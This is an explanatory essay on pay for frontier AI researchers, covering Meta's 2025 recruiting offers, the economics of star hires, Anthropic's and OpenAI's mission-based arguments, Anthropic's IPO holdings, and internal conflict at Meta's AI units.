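Sam Altman claimed that Meta was making "giant offers to a lot of people on our team", with $100 million signing bonuses and even more in yearly pay, Axios reported. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called this "dishonest" in a leaked staff meeting. He objected to the suggestion that everyone was getting such an offer and said that OpenAI was making counter-offers, according to *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* (Shibu, 2025). Lucas Beyer, who had just left OpenAI for Meta with two colleagues, wrote that none of the three had received $100 million.

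Bosworth's denial was narrower than it sounded. He accepted that Meta was paying a premium for a small number of leaders and, according to WIRED, said that $100 million was the total pay offered to some recruits. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also said the offers were real, according to 宁明亮Seerning.

WIRED reported that Meta made offers of up to $300 million, including more than $100 million for the first year. At least ten went to OpenAI staff, but none of the people who had left OpenAI for Meta had received one, according to the passages quoted in Siegler's *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the report was false.

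In the Wall Street Journal's *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported the largest figure, a Meta offer to Andrew Tulloch that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years, but only with top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price. Stone called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous". When Tulloch joined Meta that October, The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* repeated the $1.5 billion figure, but he may have accepted different terms.

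News outlets have also reported deals that Meta's recruits accepted. The New York Times put 24-year-old researcher Matt Deitke's package at $250 million over four years, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). Bloomberg reported $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's team for large AI models. Meta declined to discuss recruits' pay with Axios.

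| Reported offer | Source of the claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million in total pay for some recruits | Bosworth, at a leaked staff meeting | Confirmed by Bosworth, according to WIRED |
| $100 million signing bonuses | Altman | Disputed by Bosworth and Beyer |
| Up to $300 million over four years | WIRED | Disputed by Meta |
| Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, for Tulloch | Wall Street Journal | Disputed by Meta; Tulloch declined |
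| $250 million over four years, for Deitke | New York Times | Reported |
| $200 million over several years, for Pang | Bloomberg | Reported |

Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Altman wanted to keep his staff, and Siegler thought Bosworth was trying to calm Meta employees who earned much less than the recruits.

### What a $300 million researcher would have to add

In July 2025 Meta expected to make between $66 billion and $72 billion in capital investments that year, mostly in servers, data centres and networks. A package worth $75 million a year is about 0.1% of the higher figure, so it would pay for itself if the researcher made that investment 0.1% more valuable. Budgets have grown since, and the four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, according to 宁明亮Seerning. That is an average of about $175 billion each, which lowers the required gain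 to about 0.04%.

This calculation understates the required gain, because much of the equipment is not used for training frontier models. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that the company also needed the equipment to recommend posts, choose advertisements and run finished models for users. She did not say how much went to each. If a quarter of the $72 billion went to work that the researcher could improve, the required gain would be about 0.4%.

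The calculation also assumes that the lab would otherwise leave the job empty, when in practice it would hire the next-best candidate. The economist Robert Frank makes the right comparison in an example about chief executives. A company with $10 billion in annual earnings has two finalists, and the better one would raise earnings by 3% more than the other. Choosing the better finalist gains the company $300 million, which it should weigh against any extra pay.

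If the next-best researcher would work for $10 million a year, the star costs an extra $65 million. The table shows the gains needed to cover the star's full pay and the gains needed to cover only the extra $65 million.

| Spending the researcher can improve | Total gain needed to cover $75 million | Gain over the next-best candidate needed to cover $65 million |
|---|---|---|
| $72 billion | 0.10% | 0.09% |
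| $36 billion | 0.21% | 0.18% |
| $18 billion | 0.42% | 0.36% |
| $7.2 billion | 1.04% | 0.90% |

The percentages in the last column are slightly lower but much harder to achieve. A star paid $75 million who improved $18 billion of spending by 1% would add $180 million a year. If the next-best candidate would have improved it by 0.8% for $10 million in pay, the lab would have gained $144 million without the star. The star's extra $36 million would not cover the extra $65 million in pay.

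Both calculations also value the equipment at cost. If the investment returned only 50 cents on the dollar, the required gains would double. Li told investors that generative AI would not contribute much revenue in 2025 or 2026, so Meta was making the hires based on a forecast.

A pay package may cost less than its headline value. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* describes share grants that depend on performance and may take more than four years to vest, and payouts that may vary with Meta's share price. These terms only partly protect Meta against a bad hire. Advertising brought in about 98% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2025, so the share price could rise even if the new lab achieved little.

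Zuckerberg was right that researchers' pay is small compared with the cost of data centres, so the labs can afford the packages. Whether the packages are worth the money depends on how much better each recruit is than the next-best candidate, which nobody outside the labs has measured.

### Can a lab tell who made the difference?

Zuckerberg himself called frontier research "a group science project" in an interview published in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. When 50 people build a model together, it is hard to tell what each person contributed. Sports teams can consult detailed statistics on players they want to buy, but much of a frontier researcher's work is secret. Recruiters rely instead on published papers and citation counts, according to Dow Jones' *Mark Zuckerberg’s Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach* (2025).

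Defenders of high pay can reply that teamwork makes each person matter more. Zuckerberg said that someone who did not pull their weight on Meta's small team had a "huge negative effect", according to Fortune (2025). A training run might have ten steps, each handled by a different person, and fail if any step goes wrong. If nine people get their step right 99% of the time and the tenth only 90%, the run succeeds 82% of the time. Replacing the tenth person with someone as reliable as the others raises the run's success rate to 90%.

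This is a good reason to be selective, but it supports high pay for all ten people, because replacing any of them with someone less reliable would do the same damage. The example is weaker support for paying one member of the team many times as much as another.

Bosworth's account of Llama 4, the disappointing model that preceded the hiring drive, also suggests that star researchers cannot fix every problem. In *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said that Meta had put all its promising ideas into Llama 3 and had no exploratory work left for Llama 4, which fell behind on reasoning and other techniques. That sounds like a failure of planning at least as much as a shortage of talent, although Bosworth thinks the researchers hired in 2025 have since helped.

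He also said that Meta rents models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A researcher who helps Meta build its own model is therefore worth only what that model adds beyond the ones Meta can rent. Bosworth answered that having its own competitive model limits what suppliers can charge Meta. That benefit is real, but smaller than the full value of having a frontier model.

### Scarce people or too few chances?

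The pool of proven researchers may be small partly because labs give few people the chance to prove themselves. In his lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities*, the economist David Autor (2026) notes that people with mediocre talent can command very high pay, and asks how much of the scarcity of talent comes from a failure to discover others. A lab that lets a newcomer direct an expensive training run bears the cost if the run fails, but if it succeeds, rivals can see that the newcomer is good and make an offer. Each lab therefore has a reason to let others test newcomers and to bid for researchers with a track record, which keeps the pool small and pay high.

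Some labs look for unproven people. Jin and Hagey reported that Safe Superintelligence, the start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, hired little-known technologists he could mentor and discouraged them from naming the company on LinkedIn. Zuckerberg could answer that this takes too long if superintelligence is two or three years away. His argument for buying proven talent therefore depends on his forecast, and a lab that expected slower progress would have more reason to train its own researchers.

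### How long the knowledge lasts

A recruit's knowledge of how to train models may also lose value quickly. Zuckerberg said in the Sources interview that the technical skills of researchers who become managers "start decaying pretty quickly". Even researchers who keep working on models may lose their advantage, because, according to 智能涌现, their training recipes spread when people move between companies.

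If a researcher's contribution halved every year, the four-year total would be 1.875 times the first year's contribution. To justify $300 million in pay, the researcher would have to add $160 million in the first year. That is about 0.22% of $72 billion, more than double the 0.1% in the simple calculation.

The best reply is that labs are also paying for a researcher's ability to find new techniques, which should outlast any particular one. A lead of a few months may also be valuable in itself. The terms WIRED reported, which put more than a third of the money in the first year, would suit a lab that wanted results at once, but they would give the researcher less reason to stay.

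### Bidding to keep people from rivals

A high offer may reflect the competition between companies more than the research itself. 宁明亮Seerning argues that companies base their offers on how much they would lose if a competitor hired the person instead. He calls the result a "bottleneck premium" because it goes to whoever has the scarcest skill at the time. If another skill becomes scarcer, the premium goes to people who have that skill, even though the first researcher is as able as before.

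A bidding war for a researcher could leave two labs worse off. Suppose hiring the researcher would gain either lab $40 million and cost the other $60 million in lost business. Each lab would bid up to $100 million, the difference between gaining $40 million and losing $60 million. The winner would pay about $100 million for a $40 million gain and finish $60 million down, the same as the loser. Both would have done better if neither had bid, but a lab that dropped out alone would still lose $60 million if the other hired the researcher.

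An enormous offer can therefore be rational for Meta even if the researcher adds much less than the offer is worth. This supports Zuckerberg's claim that labs have to compete, but it weakens the inference that someone paid $75 million a year must be producing close to that much value. Mann thought the offers were cheap compared with the value the companies create. The offers also depend on how much cash the companies have to spend, and 宁明亮Seerning expects pay to fall if investment slows and borrowing becomes harder. Zuckerberg told Sources that an AI bubble was "quite possible".

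High pay does not always persuade researchers to move. Jin and Hagey report that OpenAI researchers who turned Meta down thought OpenAI was closer to human-level AI, preferred a smaller company, or did not want their work to serve an advertising-driven product. Deedy Das, an investor who had spoken to several of the researchers Zuckerberg was trying to recruit, told Goldman that more researchers were mercenary than admitted it, but that many were already too rich to be bought.

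## The case for even pay and a shared mission

In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the best-known argument against Zuckerberg's approach when he explained why Anthropic would not match Meta's offers. His main concern was fairness between colleagues. Sam Altman had made a related argument to OpenAI's staff a few weeks earlier, focusing mainly on people's reasons for doing the work. Together, their arguments suggest that a lab does better research if it pays similar people similarly and relies on a shared purpose to keep them.

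### Why Anthropic would not match Meta

Amodei said on the Big Technology Podcast (transcribed by The Singju Post) that Anthropic assigns each recruit a level and does not negotiate it. When Meta began approaching his staff, he told the whole company that Anthropic would not make exceptions in response to individual offers. He argued that if Zuckerberg threw a dart at a board and hit your name, "that doesn't mean that you should be paid 10 times more" than an equally skilled colleague.

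The case for even pay still allows large differences in pay between levels. Amodei said that Anthropic could compete with much richer companies because of its "talent density", which is close to Zuckerberg's own view of how much ability matters. The two disagree about whether a rival's offer should change what someone earns.

Matching outside offers can also cost a lab far more than the raises for the researchers who received them. Suppose a lab has 50 equally able researchers who each earn $2 million a year, and Meta offers five of them $20 million. Matching those five offers would cost an extra $90 million a year. The other 45 could then fairly ask why they earn a tenth as much, and raising their pay too would cost another $810 million. If the lab refused, they would learn that they need an offer from Meta to get a raise.

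The dart comparison is the weakest part of the argument because it implies that Meta chose researchers at random. Meta's recruiters looked at papers and citation counts, which are crude measures but better than chance. If rivals can tell which researchers are better than their level suggests, a lab that ties pay to fixed levels will tend to lose them. The policy therefore works only if those researchers have reasons other than pay to stay.

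Amodei said Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", which he thought was the mission, and that far fewer people had left Anthropic than other companies. Burleigh (2025) also mentioned Anthropic's high retention rate alongside his refusal to match Meta's offers. But that rate describes people hired well before Meta made those offers, so it cannot show that the refusal worked.

Anthropic also had less money than Meta. Amodei put its total funding at a little under $20 billion, so refusing to match offers suited its budget. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments. If Anthropic still refuses to match offers now that it can afford to, that will be stronger evidence of principle than its refusal in 2025 was.

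### Altman's missionaries and mercenaries

Altman wrote his memo after Meta hired several OpenAI researchers. *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg’s AI recruitment drive* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called Meta's behaviour "somewhat distasteful". According to Futurism's *Leaky Ship*, he said Meta had failed to get the people it most wanted, and that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". He also predicted that Meta's methods would cause "very deep cultural problems".

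But the memo also gave staff financial reasons to stay. Altman told them that OpenAI's shares had "much, much more upside" than Meta's, according to TipRanks, and that the company was reviewing pay across its research organisation, according to Gizmodo. Mark Chen promised "creative ways to recognize and reward top talent", Kopytoff reported. This approach to pay is closer to Zuckerberg's than to Amodei's. Altman did not argue for even pay, and a lab whose staff share a mission could still pay some of them much more than others.

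### How fairness and purpose could improve research

The argument begins with the claim that research depends on people sharing unfinished ideas. Suppose an experiment fails after using $500,000 of computing time, and four other teams are about to try the same thing. A researcher who mentions the failure over lunch saves the lab up to $2 million, but that conversation will never appear in a paper or a performance review. Sharing a promising idea early can help even more, but a colleague may finish it and take the credit.

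People have less reason to take that risk if they think rewards are arbitrary. A researcher who believes that outside fame determines pay may withhold a result until they can put their name on it. The argument is strongest when it distinguishes arbitrary pay from unequal pay. Someone may accept that a colleague earns more after a promotion under known rules, but resent the same gap if it resulted from a phone call from Mark Zuckerberg. Experiments on pay gaps give this some support, especially when workers cannot see what a better-paid colleague does better.

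Levels do not remove the temptation to hoard ideas, however. If promotion is the main way to earn more, researchers have a reason to compete for the credit that leads to it. To counter this, a lab would have to reward people for helping colleagues, which is harder to measure than their own results.

Amodei and Altman also think that people who come for pay will leave for pay. A researcher who moved because one lab offered three times as much will presumably listen when another offers five times as much. Amodei said the people who accept Meta's money are probably those who cared least about their old lab's mission. If so, this selection effect gives Meta the least committed researchers and raises average commitment at Anthropic.

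Researchers who join a lab for its mission can also leave because of it, though. A group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction. A shared mission helps a lab keep researchers only while they think the lab serves it, and high pay cannot easily make up for the loss of that belief.

The last step in the argument is that people will stay for less pay if they believe in their employer's purpose. Vanessa Burbano tested a similar claim in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), using experiments on online job marketplaces. Workers who had read about an employer's socially responsible activities asked for less pay than those who had not. These were short jobs for strangers, which are quite different from a career at a frontier lab, and a study of biologists offers a closer comparison.

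### What biologists gave up to publish

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern asked whether researchers accept lower salaries from employers that let them take part in open science. This is hard to answer because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. If an economist simply compared the salaries of people who could publish with those of people who could not, differences in ability could hide the salary that researchers give up to publish.

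Stern avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists leaving postdoctoral posts, the temporary research jobs many scientists take after a doctorate, and asked about the offer they accepted and the ones they turned down. A person's ability is the same across all their offers, so it cannot explain why one pays less than another.

| | Offer that allows publishing | Offer that forbids it | Offer accepted |
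|---|---|---|---|
| More able biologist | $100,000 | $125,000 | The one that allows publishing |
| Less able biologist | $70,000 | $87,500 | The one that forbids it |

Each biologist's offer with publishing was 20% lower than the other offer. Publishing appears to go with higher pay only when we look at the accepted jobs alone, which paid $100,000 with publishing and $87,500 without it. In Stern's data, too, the discount appeared only when he compared offers to the same person. It was roughly a fifth to a quarter of salary, and it remained when he left out university jobs.

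Some of the biologists may have accepted the discount as an investment in their careers, since papers build a reputation that can lead to better-paid jobs later. The biologists also differed from one another. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach, in *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), asked science and engineering doctoral students how much extra pay they would want in return for giving up publishing. The answers ranged from nothing to very large sums.

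Stern's study supports the general claim that researchers will trade money for something they value. But he measured the value of being allowed to publish, and frontier labs often restrict publication. In the same podcast interview, Amodei declined to explain why Claude was so good at programming. Belief in the lab's mission would therefore have to make up for a loss of openness that many of Stern's biologists would have wanted more pay to accept.

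The size of the discount is a bigger problem. A biologist who accepts 25% less gives up a quarter of the pay they could have had, while a researcher who refuses ten times their current pay gives up 90%. Stern's results don't suggest that scientists would commonly give up that much. Researchers who are already rich may care less about more money, as Deedy Das suggested about some of Zuckerberg's targets, so the biologists may be a poor guide to them. In that case, wealth as well as mission helps explain the refusals.

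### What OpenAI did after the memo

OpenAI relied on money as well as a sense of mission. In August 2025, The Verge reported that the company was giving special awards to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of its staff. The amounts depended on role and seniority and would be paid quarterly over two years. Accounts differ on the size of the largest awards, from $1.5 million to several million dollars.

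These awards were broader than the counter-offers Amodei had refused to make, because people could receive one without an offer from Meta. But they went to selected technical teams, which widened the pay gap between those teams and everyone else. They also gave people a financial reason to stay, since someone with a $2 million award would receive $250,000 a quarter and would forfeit $1 million by leaving after a year.

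The changes to vesting, by contrast, made leaving easier. OpenAI shortened its vesting cliff and then abolished it, so new recruits no longer had to stay for a year to keep any shares. A lab that trusted its mission to keep people could take that risk. But the change also made OpenAI's offers more attractive, and xAI reportedly did much the same without comparable talk of missionaries.

OpenAI's actions suggest that mission alone would not have beaten Meta's money. A shared mission may still reduce how much a lab has to pay, but testing that would require knowing what OpenAI would have had to offer people who did not believe in its mission.

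### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October 2026, shows that the company's pay is high. At the third-quarter rate, staff cost an average of about $1.3 million a year each, mostly in equity. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that the company's roughly 5,300 employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards.

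At the offering price of $83, the options were worth an average of $80.09 each, or about $144 billion in total. The other awards were worth about $91 billion, which brings the combined value to about $235 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) gives a similar total of $232 billion, or about $44 million per employee. Companies normally count unvested awards in such totals, so part of the money probably still depends on employees staying.

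Employees' holdings varied widely around the average. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. If those estimates are right, around half the staff had less than $10 million while hundreds had at least ten times as much. Amodei had objected to a tenfold gap between equally skilled colleagues, but Anthropic's rising share price created gaps of that size.

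He could reply that everyone received shares under the same rules, and that early staff took a greater risk. That is a good answer if people mainly resent arbitrary treatment, but a weak one if they resent the size of the gap, because a colleague with $100 million is just as rich however the shares were awarded. The prospectus figures also can't be used to check whether Anthropic kept strictly to its levels, because they are totals for the whole company. The rumoured $40 million grant to a new graduate would be hard to reconcile with fixed levels unless others at the same level received as much.

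The prospectus also gives staff some reason to believe in the mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. These arrangements are harder to abandon than a slogan, although they leave directors plenty of room to decide what the purpose requires.

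A company whose staff are motivated by belief in its mission also depends on the leaders who inspire that belief. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business. A researcher who stays because they trust Amodei might leave if they lost that trust, even if their pay and work stayed the same.

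### The objection that staying also paid well

The main objection to the mission argument is that most of these researchers never had to choose between mission and money. Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion when Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, and at $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Cameron. New shares account for some of that increase, but anyone who held equity through the period still made a great deal of money. The fact that researchers stayed therefore doesn't show whether they did so for the mission or for the shares.

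Nobody could be sure in 2025 that the share price would rise so far, so the decision has to be judged by what people expected then. Suppose a researcher had $10 million in unvested Anthropic shares and Meta offered $50 million, with both amounts payable over the same four years. How much the researcher would give up for the mission by staying depends on how far they expected Anthropic's share price to rise.

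| Expected change in Anthropic's share price | Expected value of staying | Expected sacrifice in refusing Meta |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $10 million | $40 million |
| Triples | $30 million | $20 million |
| Rises fivefold | $50 million | None |
| Rises tenfold | $100 million | None; staying pays $50 million more |

Anthropic's staff had reason to believe the higher forecasts. In the interview about Meta's offers, Amodei said that revenue had grown tenfold in 2024 and had already more than quadrupled in the first half of 2025. Two more years of such growth would bring it to hundreds of billions of dollars, he said, though he stressed that he was not predicting this. An employee who thought such growth even fairly likely could have turned Meta down out of self-interest. Altman appealed to the same motive when he mentioned the upside in OpenAI's shares.

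Asking people about their motives would not help much, because belief in Anthropic's mission and belief in its shares tend to go together. Someone who thinks that AI will soon transform the world, and that Anthropic is best able to handle it, will probably also think that its shares are undervalued.

OpenAI seems to have lost a larger share of its researchers than Anthropic, although both companies' shares were rising in value. A defender of the mission argument can cite this difference, but Anthropic's valuation also rose faster. It roughly tripled between March and September 2025, while OpenAI's went from $300 billion in March to $500 billion in October. We would therefore expect Anthropic to keep more of its researchers whether they stayed for the money or the mission.

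A better defence is that people who turned down Meta to stay at Anthropic accepted more risk. Meta's shares were almost as good as cash, whereas Anthropic's were hard to sell and could have become worthless. A cautious person who expected Anthropic's shares to rise fivefold would still have preferred Meta's offer, so refusing it suggests either some attachment to Anthropic or unusual confidence in its prospects. The earliest employees took a larger risk because they joined when Anthropic had raised, in Amodei's words, "mere hundreds of millions" and OpenAI had billions. But people also join young companies hoping to get rich, and Anthropic's early staff did get rich.

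Fore reports that the seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each has about $19.9 billion, so together they would give away more than $110 billion and keep about $4 billion each. Keeping the pledge would be evidence about the founders' motives, but not much evidence about those of an engineer who joined in 2025.

Higher rewards make it harder to recruit people for their beliefs. Anthropic has tried to favour candidates who care more about the work than the money, according to Fore. Fortune (August 2026) quoted Aline Lerner, whose company Interviewing.io coaches job applicants, as saying that it makes sense to spend a few thousand dollars to raise a salary by $200,000. Coaching can also teach applicants how to talk about a lab's mission, whether or not they believe in it.

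### How to tell money from mission

A fall in the share price would reduce the financial reward for staying without necessarily changing the mission, and it would affect some employees more than others. If Anthropic's shares fell 90% from the offering price, to $8.30, an option at the average exercise price of $2.91 would still be in profit. An option to buy at $83 would be worth nothing if exercised, and a recent recruit paid in shares would have lost 90% of the grant's value.

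If people stay for the money, departures after such a fall should rise much more among recent recruits than among early staff. If they stay for the mission, departure rates should change less in both groups, and by similar amounts. New and long-serving employees leave at different rates anyway, so it is better to compare the change in each group's rate than the rates themselves.

The cause of the fall would also matter. If the price dropped because Anthropic had broken a safety promise, people who believed in the mission would have their own reason to leave. A fall across all AI companies would avoid that problem, but rivals would probably cut their offers too, and some people would stay because they had nowhere better to go.

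Anthropic's staff can now sell some of their shares, which tests whether they will stay once they have the money. Fore reports that they could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and will be able to sell another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave.

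A wave of resignations would not by itself show that the researchers had come for the money. Some may leave because they have earned enough, while others who came for the mission may use their fortune to pursue it elsewhere. The timing of resignations and what people do next would be better evidence. If people stay for their shares, resignations should cluster after vesting and sale dates, and people with few unvested shares should leave most often. Even a committed researcher might wait two weeks to collect $1 million, so a year's delay would be stronger evidence of a financial motive than a short one. A move to a charity at a tenth of the pay would suggest a different motive from a move to a rival that paid more.

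The most direct test would copy Stern's method. An economist could ask frontier researchers about all the offers they were weighing at one time, including the ones they refused, and compare the offers each person received. The economist would also need to record each researcher's forecast of the share prices before the outcome was known, because people who have grown rich by staying may misremember how much they expected to make.

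## What Meta's hiring boom shows about pay gaps and status inside a lab

Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree about whether a lab should build a team by paying a few outsiders far more than everyone else. Meta began this approach in June 2025, and within a year it had followed a failed AI model with a fairly competitive one. But existing staff resented the newcomers, some prominent recruits left, and by June 2026 a unit of 6,500 people was in revolt. Pay was only one of the grievances, and Meta changed so much else at the same time that it is hard to tell how much harm the pay gap did.

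### From Llama 4 to Superintelligence Labs

Meta's AI staff were already having a bad year when the hiring began. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed developers, and Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of it to raise its benchmark scores, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). In late May, chief product officer Chris Cox split the AI staff into a products team and a group called AGI Foundations, which worked on the Llama models, according to *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (Axios, 2025). Cox later lost responsibility for the AI division.

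Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI that June and made Alexandr Wang its first chief AI officer. Fortune (2025) reported that at the end of the month Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI projects under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang was 28, and his background was in building a data-labelling business rather than in research. Zuckerberg also brought in Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub, and Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT. CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025) reported that Meta had usually promoted long-serving employees to its top jobs.

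By late August Meta had hired more than 50 specialists. It then stopped most outside hiring for AI and barred existing AI staff from moving between teams, according to Quartz's *Meta said to be pausing its very expensive AI hiring spree*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. HR Grapevine's *Meta pauses AI hiring after billion-dollar recruitment spree* quotes a spokesperson who called the pause "basic organizational planning". While the ban lasted, existing researchers could not transfer to the recruits' team.

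The freeze came as Meta split Superintelligence Labs into four groups. TBD Lab (for "to be determined") would build the most advanced models. The others were a products group, an infrastructure group, and Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), the older research lab founded by Yann LeCun. Huang reported the plan in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*. Meta dissolved AGI Foundations, which was less than three months old. Several of its members left Meta around 15 August, a vesting date. The timing doesn't show why they left, because people leaving over pay, status or the failure of Llama 4 would all have had reason to wait for that date.

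### A separate lab beside Zuckerberg's office

Zuckerberg put TBD Lab next to his own office to keep it away from the company's bureaucracy, two people told Tan (2025) for *Meta’s new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company*. Entering the lab's area required a special badge. Meta's internal organisation chart hid the names of TBD Lab's members but showed others in the AI organisation, according to *Meta's elite AI unit sparks tension with old guard* (Bobrowsky, Hagey and Jin, 2025) in The Wall Street Journal. CNBC's sources said members were not on Workplace, the internal social network where Meta employees had traditionally discussed their work. By June 2026, other staff had occasionally been caught trying to sneak into the lab, according to the Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge*.

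There are good reasons to separate a team like this. New products at Meta traditionally needed input from groups responsible for design, privacy, feeds and other areas. That helps keep apps used by billions of people consistent, but it would slow down researchers who need to run an experiment and change the model the same day. Friedman thought Meta's internal software tools were a bottleneck too, because they predated the company's work with large models. Secrecy also protects training methods, which rivals can otherwise obtain by hiring anyone who has seen them.

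Zuckerberg wanted as little hierarchy as possible inside the lab. In *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports that he called the group "very flat" and said he set it no deadlines because nobody knows how long research will take. The group had about 50 members that September and about 100 by the following June. As a result, members were equal to one another but sharply separated in status from everyone else.

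Many of the people inside the badge-controlled area were the highly paid recruits. A longer-serving employee who resented them could have been objecting to their pay, their access to Zuckerberg, their secrecy, or all three.

### The first complaints and departures

Bobrowsky and colleagues reported that existing employees lobbied for raises after the recruits arrived and competed for places in the new organisation. At least one person received a grant worth millions of dollars and left anyway, saying they believed newcomers were still making several times as much.

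That departure is the most direct evidence that Meta's pay gap drove someone out. The employee was leaving despite being offered a large reward, so the complaint was about relative pay. But this is one anonymous case, and the complaint rested on what the employee believed the newcomers earned. Meta disputed the largest reported figures, and if it was telling the truth, some staff may have resented offers it never made.

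Laszlo Bock, who used to run Google's personnel department, told the Journal that a company has to prepare its culture before hiring stars. Otherwise, he said, many of them burn out or quit and the company wastes its money.

A few recruits left quickly. Ethan Knight resigned from the core team after less than a month and went back to OpenAI. Reporters often mentioned the departures of Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal alongside his, but Meta told Quiroz-Gutierrez that neither of them had started work in TBD Lab. Agarwal had joined Meta in April, before the hiring boom, and said he wanted to take "a different kind of risk". Only Knight's exit can therefore be evidence of what life was like inside the new team, and that report includes no public explanation from him.

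### The cuts at FAIR

The August reorganisation had left FAIR mostly unchanged. On 22 October Meta cut about 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs, including some at FAIR but none at TBD Lab. Wang wrote that with a smaller staff "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025).

His reasoning was the same as Zuckerberg's argument for small teams, but applied to existing employees. The recruits already had more money and better access than their colleagues, and now they also appeared to have safer jobs.

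People with knowledge of the matter told CNBC that the cuts played a key role in LeCun's decision to leave. LeCun declined to comment. He had argued for years that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence, so he also had a scientific reason to go when Meta made them central to its strategy. FAIR's troubles had started earlier. In April 2025, two months before Meta hired Wang, FAIR's head, Joelle Pineau, announced that she was leaving.

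LeCun's departure is therefore poor evidence about pay, because a lab that paid everyone equally could still lose its most famous scientist by cutting his group and backing an approach he thinks is wrong.

### Muse Spark and the argument over credit

On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from TBD Lab. Meta's published results put it close to the leading models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, it scored 89.5%, compared with 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and just under 93% for the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It led all of them on a hard set of health questions, with 42.8%. Meta acknowledged that it was behind in coding and in long autonomous tasks.

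Meta also said that Muse Spark matched the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick using less than a tenth of the computing power. Zuckerberg had been paying for gains like this. If it held at larger scale, a training run that used to cost $1 billion would cost less than $100 million, and the saving on one run would cover three of the largest packages WIRED reported. However, the tenfold figure compares Muse Spark with a Meta model that had failed. Other labs' training methods also improved over the same year, and Meta could have copied some of those improvements without hiring star researchers.

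The recruits didn't build the model alone, either. Efforts to write an entirely new training codebase ran into trouble, and Muse Spark ended up using some code and data from Llama 4, according to the Financial Times. Wang nevertheless suggested the team had developed the model "from scratch", which annoyed people who thought he was ignoring the Llama team's contribution.

That quarrel was about credit, so higher pay for the Llama team would not have resolved it. Credit matters a great deal to researchers whose work is secret. If they cannot publish, their reputation may depend entirely on what colleagues know they did. A public claim that newcomers did everything takes away some of that reputation.

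Wang's supporters can point to how quickly the group produced a respectable model. Russ Salakhutdinov, a former vice-president of AI research at Meta, told the Financial Times that the amount of work it had done was "very impressive". But a former employee said Wang and Zuckerberg had set a low bar, and several current staff said colleagues still preferred Anthropic's Claude for programming.

### The revolt over data labelling

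The largest protest came from a different part of the company. In March 2026 Meta created an applied AI engineering organisation under Maher Saba, who had worked on virtual reality. He reported to Andrew Bosworth, not to Wang. According to an internal memo, the new organisation's job was to build a "data engine" to improve Meta's models. In May the company laid off 10% of its workforce and transferred 7,000 employees to new AI projects, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg says Meta made ‘mistakes’ in AI workforce shift* (2026).

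By June, Applied AI had 6,500 people, and engineers who had been building software found themselves labelling data, which means writing or marking examples for a model to learn from, such as a programming problem with a correct solution. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that some called the unit "the gulag" and that one employee hijacked a livestream open to thousands of staff to insult an executive. Stan reports that even Bosworth called the reorganisation "atrocious".

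Meta had a reason to use engineers for this. Muse Spark was weak at coding, and an experienced programmer can write better examples than a contractor who has never maintained a large system. But the engineers had applied for a different job, and most of the industry regards this one as low-skilled. They also had very little contact with managers. Reuters reports that some managers had up to 50 people under them, so a weekly half-hour meeting with each would take 25 hours.

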